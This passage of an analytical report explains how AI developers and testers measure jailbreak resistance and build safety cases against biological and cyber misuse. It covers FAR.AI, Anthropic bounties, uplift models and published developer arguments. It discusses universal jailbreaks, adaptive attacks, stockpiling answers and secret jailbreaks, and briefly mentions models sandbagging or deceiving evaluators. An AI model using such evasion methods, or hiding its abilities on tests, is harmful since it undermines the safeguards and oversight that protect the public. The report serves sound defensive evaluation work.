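The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the expected cost, not a measured price. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks and found none that were universal. If 3 in 1,000 such attacks had been universal, the search would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is lower, and it converts that limit into a minimum expected cost. Because the figure depends on the number of attacks tried, it would have roughly doubled if FAR.AI had tried twice as many on the same models and still found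 none.

The limit of 3 in 1,000 also leaves room for 300,000 or more jailbreaks, because the building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. An attacker who knows which combinations tend to work could find one faster than by searching at random.

The results that show no universal jailbreaks in biology need extra caution, because some of the failed attacks may have worked better than they appeared to. FAR.AI graded answers automatically, and when people checked a sample, they found that the grader had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only about 67%, below the 75% bar. However, the misses may not be spread evenly, and FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 using the same grading.

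FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably produce usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI built the standard around defences that other leading developers already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that passes may still be vulnerable to harder attacks.

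The July results don't apply to newer models. Gray Swan's November rates cover some of those models and measure something different, but Google DeepMind still does worse than OpenAI. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological weapons and four times as high for chemical weapons (5.7% against 1.4%).

### Find, patch, retest

Most of these tests are meant to improve the safeguards as well as measure them. When AISI's red team breaks a system, it passes the attack to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Davies said AISI had worked this way with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers.

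The best time to run these tests is before release, because after release the public may already be using any jailbreak that a tester finds. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* gave participants early access to a system the company had not yet deployed. In a later round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company put an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Its continuous programme still includes occasional rounds on classifiers the company hopes to launch.

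Rerunning the reported attack after a fix is necessary but proves little. FAR.AI's researchers expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. A useful retest also varies the attack in this way, and includes harmless requests to check that the fix has not blocked legitimate users.

It should also cover other subjects. The ten universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar or greater number in each of the other four subjects. A new model can also lack fixes altogether. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes.

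Automation can speed up the cycle. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers, and training GPT-5.6 against its attacks made prompt injection succeed much less often. FAR.AI thinks the strongest safeguards in its July tests came from more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, which fits AISI's view that effort matters more than capability.

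### From "none found" to "safe"

A search that finds no jailbreak is evidence only about searches of the same kind. Suppose 20 experts each spend a week attacking a system and all fail. If each had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that an expert's chance of success is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, about 300 experts would have to try and fail. Even a 1% chance might be too high if there are many attackers, because the first to succeed can share the method with the rest.

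The type of attack matters at least as much as the number of testers. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Its head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal. That is reasonable for a minimum standard, because adaptive searches are too expensive to repeat across so many attacks, requests and models. But it is a serious gap in a safety case, because a determined attacker will adapt.

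OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how large the gap can be. AISI needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, probably GPT-5.5. Some weeks later, around the start of July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The results may not conflict, since OpenAI could have patched the weakness in between, or AISI's attack might have fallen short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Still, a safety case that cited only FAR.AI's fixed attacks would have left out the more worrying result.

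Testers also differ from real attackers, sometimes in ways that make test results too pessimistic. Bounty participants have permission to send thousands of harmful requests, while a real attacker who did so might soon lose their account. FAR.AI's prices include the cost of using the model but not of building the software or replacing banned accounts. A system that holds off experts for seven hours may be very well protected against a lone novice.

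Other differences make test results too optimistic. Bounties exclude people who fail the vetting or refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and these may include some of the most inventive jailbreakers. Real attackers also have no deadline, and they can wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

If a developer repairs every weakness that its red team finds and then runs the same attacks again, the success rate will fall towards zero even if the system is just as vulnerable to new attacks. The final test should therefore use attacks and questions that played no part in the repairs, ideally with new testers. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Anthropic's automated system used the same eight questions as the bounties, which allowed a fair comparison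 with the human participants, but new questions would better measure how well the classifiers work across the rest of biology.

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

A negative result would be easier to interpret if companies reported their tests in the same way. GovAI proposed how to do this for biology in June 2026, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Under its seven recommendations, developers would:

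- report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests;
- report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do;
- assess each major version of a deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers;
- specify how safeguards will get stronger as the model provides more uplift, even within one capability tier;
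- report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
- add other oversight wherever they relax the safeguards for those researchers.

FAR.AI's tests check whether a jailbroken model's answers are specific and relevant, but not whether they are correct. Reporting how well the jailbroken model performs would fill that gap. Cisco's results support assessing each deployment separately. The success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, so a single score for the model would have been badly wrong for some of its users.

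A company could also tune its classifiers to a shared benchmark without becoming safer against other attacks. Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly would help, though results from different years would then be harder to compare. Standard reporting of the testers' skill, access and hours would let readers recognise a weak search for attacks, though it would not make the search stronger.

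GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are incomplete. Current tests mostly cover safeguards at the level of the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release, which are the most likely to stop an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts. GovAI outlines a way to assess these parts too and to combine all the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. Setting those levels would require deciding how much good monitoring can make up for a classifier that experts can break within hours.

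## How test results become a safety case

A governance body deciding on a release has to weigh results in different units, such as hours of expert effort, success rates per attempt, and days to replace a banned account. None of these measures risk directly, so in a safety case the developer links the results to a level of risk and explains why a reviewer should believe the link.

### The parts of a safety case

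A safety case starts with a top claim, the conclusion the developer wants the reviewer to accept. A usable claim specifies the system, the harm and how much risk is tolerable. For example, a developer might claim that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds fewer than 250 expected deaths a year from biological weapons. That is specific enough to debate, unlike "the assistant is safe", which nobody can check.

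The developer then splits the top claim into sub-claims narrow enough to check against evidence, and argues why the evidence supports each one. For example, a sub-claim might be that a novice cannot get sustained help past the classifiers, and the evidence might be that hired experts tried for 40 hours and failed. The argument would be that experts are better at this than novices and tried at least as hard. The developer must also assume that the classifiers running after release are the ones the experts attacked.

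Finally, the developer lists known reasons the claim might be false even if the evidence is accurate. Safety engineers call these defeaters. In this example, someone more skilled might publish a jailbreak that a novice could copy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the developer sets out the positive case, the doubts about it, and the risk that remains after answering them.

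*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each doubt, or "defeater", was included, what assumption lies behind it, and how badly it would damage the argument. These notes matter most when the developer dismisses a doubt, because they let a reviewer check the reasoning. The paper also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts so easy to answer that they make a case look better tested than it is.

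### Inability and control

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help cause severe harm. In a control safety case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that safeguards keep that capability away from people who would misuse it.

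Evidence for inability comes from capability evaluations. Testers cannot ethically find out whether an amateur with a model can build a weapon, so they set related tasks and see whether the model fails. Failure is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Google DeepMind cites researchers who raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and having it reason step by step. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail.

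An inability argument is simpler than a control argument because the developer does not have to predict what attackers will try. But it fails once the model reaches the capability threshold, and developers are working to make their models more capable. A control argument can still hold above the threshold, but only if the safeguards withstand people who are trying to defeat them.

Google DeepMind suggests that red teams test the assumptions a safety case depends on. The testers pick one, such as the assumption that the classifiers detect questions about a particular stage of weapons work, and look for cases where it fails. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. Since a real attacker may put in far more effort than the red team, Google DeepMind would give the testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser classifier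 settings. It concedes that methods for turning such test results into a number sufficient to decide on a release are underdeveloped.

### A complete example for misuse

A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presented one way to reach such a number. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. Novices are people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily patching.

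Threat-model experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the harmful project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards never see these requests, so they cannot tune the safeguards to them. If the requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but then has to show that the safeguards resist both equally well.

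A red team tries to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and any wording. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, which is more informative than the time to a first success. A tester who spends 30 hours on the first answer and a few minutes on each of the rest has found something close to a universal jailbreak, whereas one who needs five hours for every answer gets the first one sooner but has not found such a jailbreak.

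Pay can also affect how hard testers try. Contractors get a bonus for results. They hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might not try very hard to prevent it.

Account bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but learn when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, the developer has another red team try to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that this red team could not use. For example, if a tester would have been banned three times and a new account takes four days to obtain, the developer adds 12 days to that tester's time.

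The patching schedule needs a similar correction, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in an afternoon, before the daily patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker would benefit from no more than three answers a day, so in the test the developer patches after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The developer next puts the adjusted curves into an uplift model, which converts time into expected harm:

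expected harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist. The developer calculates the harm for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the harm the release adds.

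Safeguards enter the model only as a delay:

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests of an unprotected model. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days. With invented figures, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days. If evasion adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. In this analysis, safeguards reduce harm because some attackers give up before then. The red team can measure the added 90 days, but not how many attackers would keep going for all 120.

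If the estimate is below the developer's threshold, the developer releases the model and keeps testing the safeguards. The red team now also searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to use the model's help.

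The finished safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims. Its main branches are as follows.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of the capability evaluations |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | The only difference is how often patching runs |
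| Red-teamers are more capable than novices, and motivated | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think that deception and data poisoning are implausible |
| The time penalty for bans is cautious | The separate test, adjusted by experts |
| The uplift model does not understate risk, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert assessment |
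| The developer will correct problems within a month and keep the safeguards in place | Written policies, and the lack of any likely outsider able to remove the safeguards |

The claim in the first row is an inability argument, so even a case about safeguards depends on the model being unable to do harm in other ways. It also leaves out trained scientists, who would need a separate argument. The claim about deception relies on the limits of models in early 2025, so a developer would have to re-examine it for each new generation.

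The full tree has eleven claims at its lowest level. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is only 57% (0.95¹¹). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes this general difficulty and adds that the independence assumption is questionable. The system could still be safe if one claim is false, because a cautious estimate elsewhere may make up for it, so 57% is not the chance that the system is safe. But a reviewer who finds every branch fairly convincing should not assume that the whole case is equally convincing.

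### Expected harm and the time to fix a jailbreak

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how such a model is useful. People make 200 attempts a year to build a biological weapon, and each success kills 10,000 people. An AI model without safeguards raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.15 percentage points. The AI model would therefore add 0.3 expected successes a year (200 × 0.0015), or 3,000 expected deaths.

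Safeguards that remove 95% of this harm leave 150 deaths a year. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that restores full help to half the attackers, that half adds deaths at a rate of 1,500 a year and the other half at 75, for a combined rate of 1,575 while the jailbreak works.

| Situation | Expected deaths added in a year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3,000 |
| Safeguards working all year | 150 |
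| Jailbreak public for 10 days | 189 |
| Jailbreak public for 30 days | 267 |
| Jailbreak public all year | 1,575 |

Each day of the jailbreak adds about 3.9 expected deaths ((1,575 − 150) ÷ 365). If the developer's limit is 250 a year, that leaves room for 100 more deaths than the 150 expected when safeguards work, and the jailbreak would use this up in about 25 days. In general, if *B* is the yearly harm when safeguards work, *J* is the yearly rate during a jailbreak and *L* is the yearly limit, a jailbreak can last 365 × (*L* − *B*) ÷ (*J* − *B*) days before expected harm reaches the limit.

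This gives the response protocol a target: within 25 days of a jailbreak becoming public, the team has to notice it, judge how serious it is, fix it and test the fix. A team that usually takes ten days to notice has about 15 left for the rest. The 25 days are also the total for the year, so with four such jailbreaks the team would have about six days for each. Clymer and colleagues' one-month period would be slightly too long here, even for a single jailbreak.

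Whether a failure exceeds the limit also depends on how the limit is defined. A limit on total harm over the year can allow a short failure, but this jailbreak would exceed a limit on the rate of harm at any moment on the first day.

### When attempts are not evenly spread

Like the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, the calculation assumes that attempts arrive evenly through the year. Their simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts. They admit that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. The assumption about jailbreaks is hard to make cautious, because a public jailbreak might prompt more attempts. Attackers who had given up could return, and patient ones could wait for the next jailbreak.

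If attempts triple while the jailbreak is public and half the attackers still use it, the developer has 8 days instead of 25, or about 5 days if all the additional attackers use it.

Attackers could also stockpile answers. If an attempt takes six months, about 100 are under way at any time. The calculation in effect assumes that the jailbreak helps these attackers only on the days it works. If half of them could collect every answer they need in one afternoon, that would add about 710 expected deaths (50 × 14.25), however quickly the developer fixed the flaw.

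Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers gain little from extra answers in a day. Anthropic similarly assumes that a weapons project needs answers over weeks. A developer that doubts the assumption should limit how much one account can extract in a day, since faster patching would not help.

Barrett and colleagues usefully ask whether a simplification of this kind is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The assumption that attempts are evenly spread is true enough for estimating a year's harm while the safeguards hold, because the timing of attempts then makes no difference, but it is not true enough for setting a response time.

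### Guessed inputs

One objection is that nobody knows how many attempts there are or how many people a success would kill, and experience will not settle this soon. In the invented example, the chance of a year with no added success is about 74% (*e*<sup>−0.3</sup>) even without safeguards, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how much experts can disagree about risk estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs to a risk model for one kind of attack, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Estimates for biological weapons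 are probably less reliable, because biological attacks are rarer than cyberattacks.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose each of the four inputs in the example (attempts, uplift, deaths, and the share of harm that gets past the safeguards) could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the combined estimate could still be wrong by a factor of nine. The best guess of 150 deaths then becomes a range from 17 to 1,350. The average over that range is about 370, because the true number can be at most 150 below the best guess but could be 1,200 above it. A developer that compared only its best guess with the limit of 250 would approve the release even though the average exceeds the limit.

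Murray, Barrett and colleagues include the uncertainty in the calculation. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges to produce a range of outcomes. Using numbers also reveals disagreements that words can hide. Two experts can both say that a model "significantly" increases risk when one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold one.

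This answer works well for comparing rates of harm. In the example, the jailbreak makes the rate 10.5 times as high, and that ratio depends only on how well the safeguards work and how many attackers use the jailbreak, both of which red-teaming and monitoring can help estimate. The answer is much weaker for checking a rate against a fixed limit. If a successful attack kills 5,000 people instead of 10,000, the time available to fix the jailbreak rises from 25 days to 90. If it kills 20,000, the release exceeds the limit even before a jailbreak appears.

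Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy" and suggest choosing cautious inputs, but the effects of those choices multiply. Six cautious choices that each double the estimate would make it 64 times as large, and a company that keeps getting alarming results from such a model may start to ignore them. They also don't settle how to handle harms that take only a few requests or a few days, for which a month's grace period is useless.

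### Authors who want approval

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* objects that writing one puts researchers under pressure to argue that the model is safe. This pressure is worse because the company would very likely release the model even without a good argument. Redwood Research would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. It would also want outsiders with no financial interest to review these reports.

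The usual reply is that the burden of proof should stay with the developer, because a company that only has to report evidence of danger can avoid looking for any and then treat the lack of evidence as permission to release. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden, but it expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that exposing a bad one would stop a release. It would still let developers include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. That seems the best arrangement, since renaming the document will not remove the pressure to play down problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the "risk cases" that Haddon-Cave had wanted, according to Feakins and colleagues.

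Outside review is a more direct remedy. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined an argument that Google DeepMind had published about a misaligned model. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system was not safe to deploy. They judged that the test results only weakly supported the claims that mattered for deployment. The developer's own list of doubts had included only some of their concerns.

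The review took about four person-months of work over three months, which is a long time to delay a commercial release. It was possible only because Google DeepMind had published the argument. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers and regulators would need to build the capacity to review safety cases. Until they do, a company that wants a quick decision will have to rely mostly on its own staff for the review.

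### What safety engineers would add

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases start too late. Their complaint applies to Clymer and colleagues' example, in which the developer never has to explain why it left dangerous material in the training data.

They also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for a claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, because the template attaches evidence but gives no argument connecting it to the claim. Clymer and colleagues' example has the same weakness wherever its only support is the words "expert assessment". A reviewer needs to know who the experts were, what they considered and why they reached that view.

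British safety law also requires companies to do more than stay below a limit. They must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented example, a developer at 150 expected deaths would be below the limit of 250 but would still have to adopt a cheap safeguard that cut the figure to 100. This rule suits AI well because it depends less on the guessed inputs. A safeguard that removes a third of the remaining harm at little cost is worth having whether the true figure is 15 expected deaths or 1,500.

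Feakins and colleagues also want developers to keep a hazard log, which records each danger and what was done about it, and to name a person who is responsible for accepting whatever risk remains. Their sample argument covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, with controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. It covers more of a model's life than Clymer and colleagues' example, but its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, and it does not estimate how much the controls reduce the risk. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some established methods, such as mathematical proofs of a program's behaviour, will probably not work well on large neural networks.

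Barrett and colleagues worry about a newer version of paper safety, in which a company could have a polished safety case that nobody there really understands. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, but companies now work under great time pressure and can have AI generate documents that look coherent. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person approving a release should have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Someone who understood the invented example, for instance, could predict that a jailbreak left public for 40 days would take the year's total past 300. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and devised questions of this sort, but they have not yet put them to a real decision-maker.

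## Safety arguments that developers have published

Several developers have published arguments for releasing models that might be dangerous. Two of the most detailed are Anthropic's arguments about biological weapons, one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and one for all its models in February 2026. Both are mainly control arguments, which depend on the safeguards working.

### The May 2025 argument for Claude Opus 4

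Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic said it could not put a well-grounded number on the risk or on how robust the safeguards needed to be. It therefore interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get a weapon, and to place significant obstacles along them. It acknowledged stricter readings, under which it would have to stop every attack or also guard against unlikely routes, but rejected them as disproportionate.

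Anthropic was open about the uncertainty, but its interpretation makes the conclusion hard to dispute, because a reviewer can agree that an obstacle is significant without knowing whether it is big enough.

To show how big the obstacle was, Anthropic relied heavily on a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after they had answers to seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours of active work.

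The production classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic pointed out that either change could have made them easier to bypass.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It graded answers by counting the specific details that an unprotected model usually gave. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as high as the unprotected ones. The jailbroken answers did slightly better on one question (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic described the unprotected scores as consistently much higher. Part of the shortfall arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed.

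A small trial tested the same claim more directly. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The last group did no better than the people with only the internet, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups.

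A control argument needs more evidence like this, because the trial measured how much useful help got past the safeguards, not just whether any did. But with groups of eight, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

Before release, Anthropic also ran the candidate classifiers on several sets of questions. The classifiers blocked 100% of the material from an internal trial on planning an attack, 72.3% of an external virology test, and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions on weapons-related knowledge. Both external tests leave out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figures are not alarming, but they are hard to interpret. The 100% figure is reassuring, but it comes from material that Anthropic keeps private.

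Anthropic had stronger evidence that it could repair its safeguards. It split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on the results. The later attacks then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Building and evaluating the new classifier took under three hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected deeper flaws to take weeks or months to fix.

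### The February 2026 argument

In its first risk report, Anthropic assessed all its models together, including any it used only internally. It required its stronger tier of protections, ASL-3, for any model roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. This tier covered models such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and less capable older models had only baseline protections such as refusal training.

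For the weaker models, Anthropic made an inability argument, saying they would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. The tests give this some support, since Sonnet 4 helped people much less than Opus 4 did in the weapons-acquisition trial. But on one multi-step virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, just below the 0.8 that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. The scores show that these models are weaker, but it still takes judgement to decide whether they are weak enough for the argument to hold.

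For the stronger models, Anthropic combined several defences: classifier guards, a bug bounty, outside red teams, firms hired to search for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and fixes for the problems found. To protect public safety, it redacted a whole section on its safeguards.

Anthropic now relies less on offline monitoring of stored conversations, which was meant to reveal jailbreaks in use. It said it had not found the method "actionable enough to prioritize". The change may be a sensible use of staff time, but it also weakens the evidence for another premise, that effective jailbreaks are rare.

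**Public jailbreaks.** Anthropic considers the most likely danger to be a publicly known universal jailbreak that gives an attacker sustained help. It had not heard of any since it launched the new classifiers in May 2025. This is useful evidence, but nine months is a short record. If such jailbreaks appeared at random, four times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months (*e*<sup>−3</sup>). At that rate, one would be available about one day in nine if each worked for ten days, and one day in three if each worked for 30 days. The second figure is well above the one day in five to ten that Anthropic had predicted as a maximum.

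How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks therefore matters as much as how many there are. Anthropic admitted taking longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty participants and red teams reported privately.

An attacker might find a jailbreak and keep it secret. In 2025 Anthropic called this unlikely because bounty participants or people posting online would probably find the same jailbreak first. In 2026 it called this plausible, but argued that extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks, that most of them seemed to make the model much less capable, and that fixing one might also block others that exploit the same weakness. Anthropic thought an attacker was less likely to buy a jailbreak on the black market, since the seller would have to avoid every customer who might report it for the bounty.

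The strength of the argument from testing is limited by the testers' ability to find attacks. Later in 2026, Anthropic's automated system found stronger attacks than the bounty participants had.

Anthropic exempts some users from the classifier guards. A major life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred users elsewhere have them. Anthropic is also willing to serve any number of authorised US government users without the guards on isolated, classified networks. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation.

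With this many exemptions, even a small risk per person adds up. If each of the 10,000 users has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping a weapon maker or having their access taken over by one, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 10%. At one in a million per user, it is about 1%. Anthropic publishes no estimate of this kind. It judges the route "unlikely, though not implausible", citing its vetting, its monitoring of exempted customers and the security it requires of them.

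Anthropic also considers whether an attacker could steal the model's weights or piece together help by asking harmless-looking questions. It redacted one further route entirely.

Anthropic concluded from all this that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", a conclusion it revised in August 2026. It described the risk it adds given other companies' models the same way, as well as the risk if every developer behaved as it does. It did not say what probability or number of deaths "very low" means, so later events could hardly prove the conclusion wrong. The table separates the measurements behind the conclusion from the judgements.

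| Premise | What Anthropic measured | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Some models need only baseline protections | Test scores and a small planning trial | Where to draw the line |
| A weapon maker needs help over weeks or months | Little, directly | How real projects would go |
| The classifiers are hard to get past | Hours of expert effort and block rates | Whether real attackers resemble the testers |
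| Public universal jailbreaks are rare | Bounty reports and searches by hired firms | Whether these would have found one |
| Private jailbreaks add little risk | How many testers found, with limited tests of answer quality | What skilled attackers keep secret |
| Exemptions add little risk | The number of exemptions | How good the vetting is |
| The overall risk is very low | No direct measurement | How the other premises combine |

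For novel weapons, Anthropic made a different argument, backed by fewer safeguards. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help to a well-resourced team, and the only current mitigation it listed was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. Its verdict was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The lower confidence is appropriate because Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail what kind of help would matter most to such a team.

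### Google's and OpenAI's equivalents

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) presents an inability argument. Google concluded that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL) and was therefore acceptable to deploy. It found that the model's answers about weapons were generally accurate but lacked the detail and novelty that an attacker with modest resources would need. It based this finding on written questions, expert red teaming, outside tests and early results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

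The cyber result was closer, reaching the alert threshold but not the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google kept safeguards in place as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

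Google changed its alert threshold for weapons between Gemini models, which makes their results hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the old threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one set of biology tests and about the same on a virology test, yet Google placed it below the new threshold, which comes from version 3.0 of its framework. Google considers that version better calibrated to real-world harm. The new threshold may well be better, but Google should also have reported how Gemini 3 Pro did against the old one, so that readers could tell how much of the different result was due to the new threshold.

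Outside specialists, whom Google did not name, used their own methods to test a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. They found that it could save trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google published only written conclusions from the weapons red teaming of Gemini 3 Pro, with no scores that another team could try to reproduce, although Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations.

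Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more of the parts of a misuse safety case. It covers whether the model might have deliberately underperformed on weapons tests, which matters because a model that hid its abilities would make an inability argument look sound. For both cyber misuse and weapons, it assesses whether the safeguards cover the right requests and whether they hold up against jailbreaks, and it includes a separate section on independent outside testing.

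AISI's attacks on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 provide some of the most useful outside evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but they do not test OpenAI's reasoning about how much residual risk is acceptable.

### The delayed release of Mythos-class models

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it did not yet have adequate safeguards. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far better than earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse".

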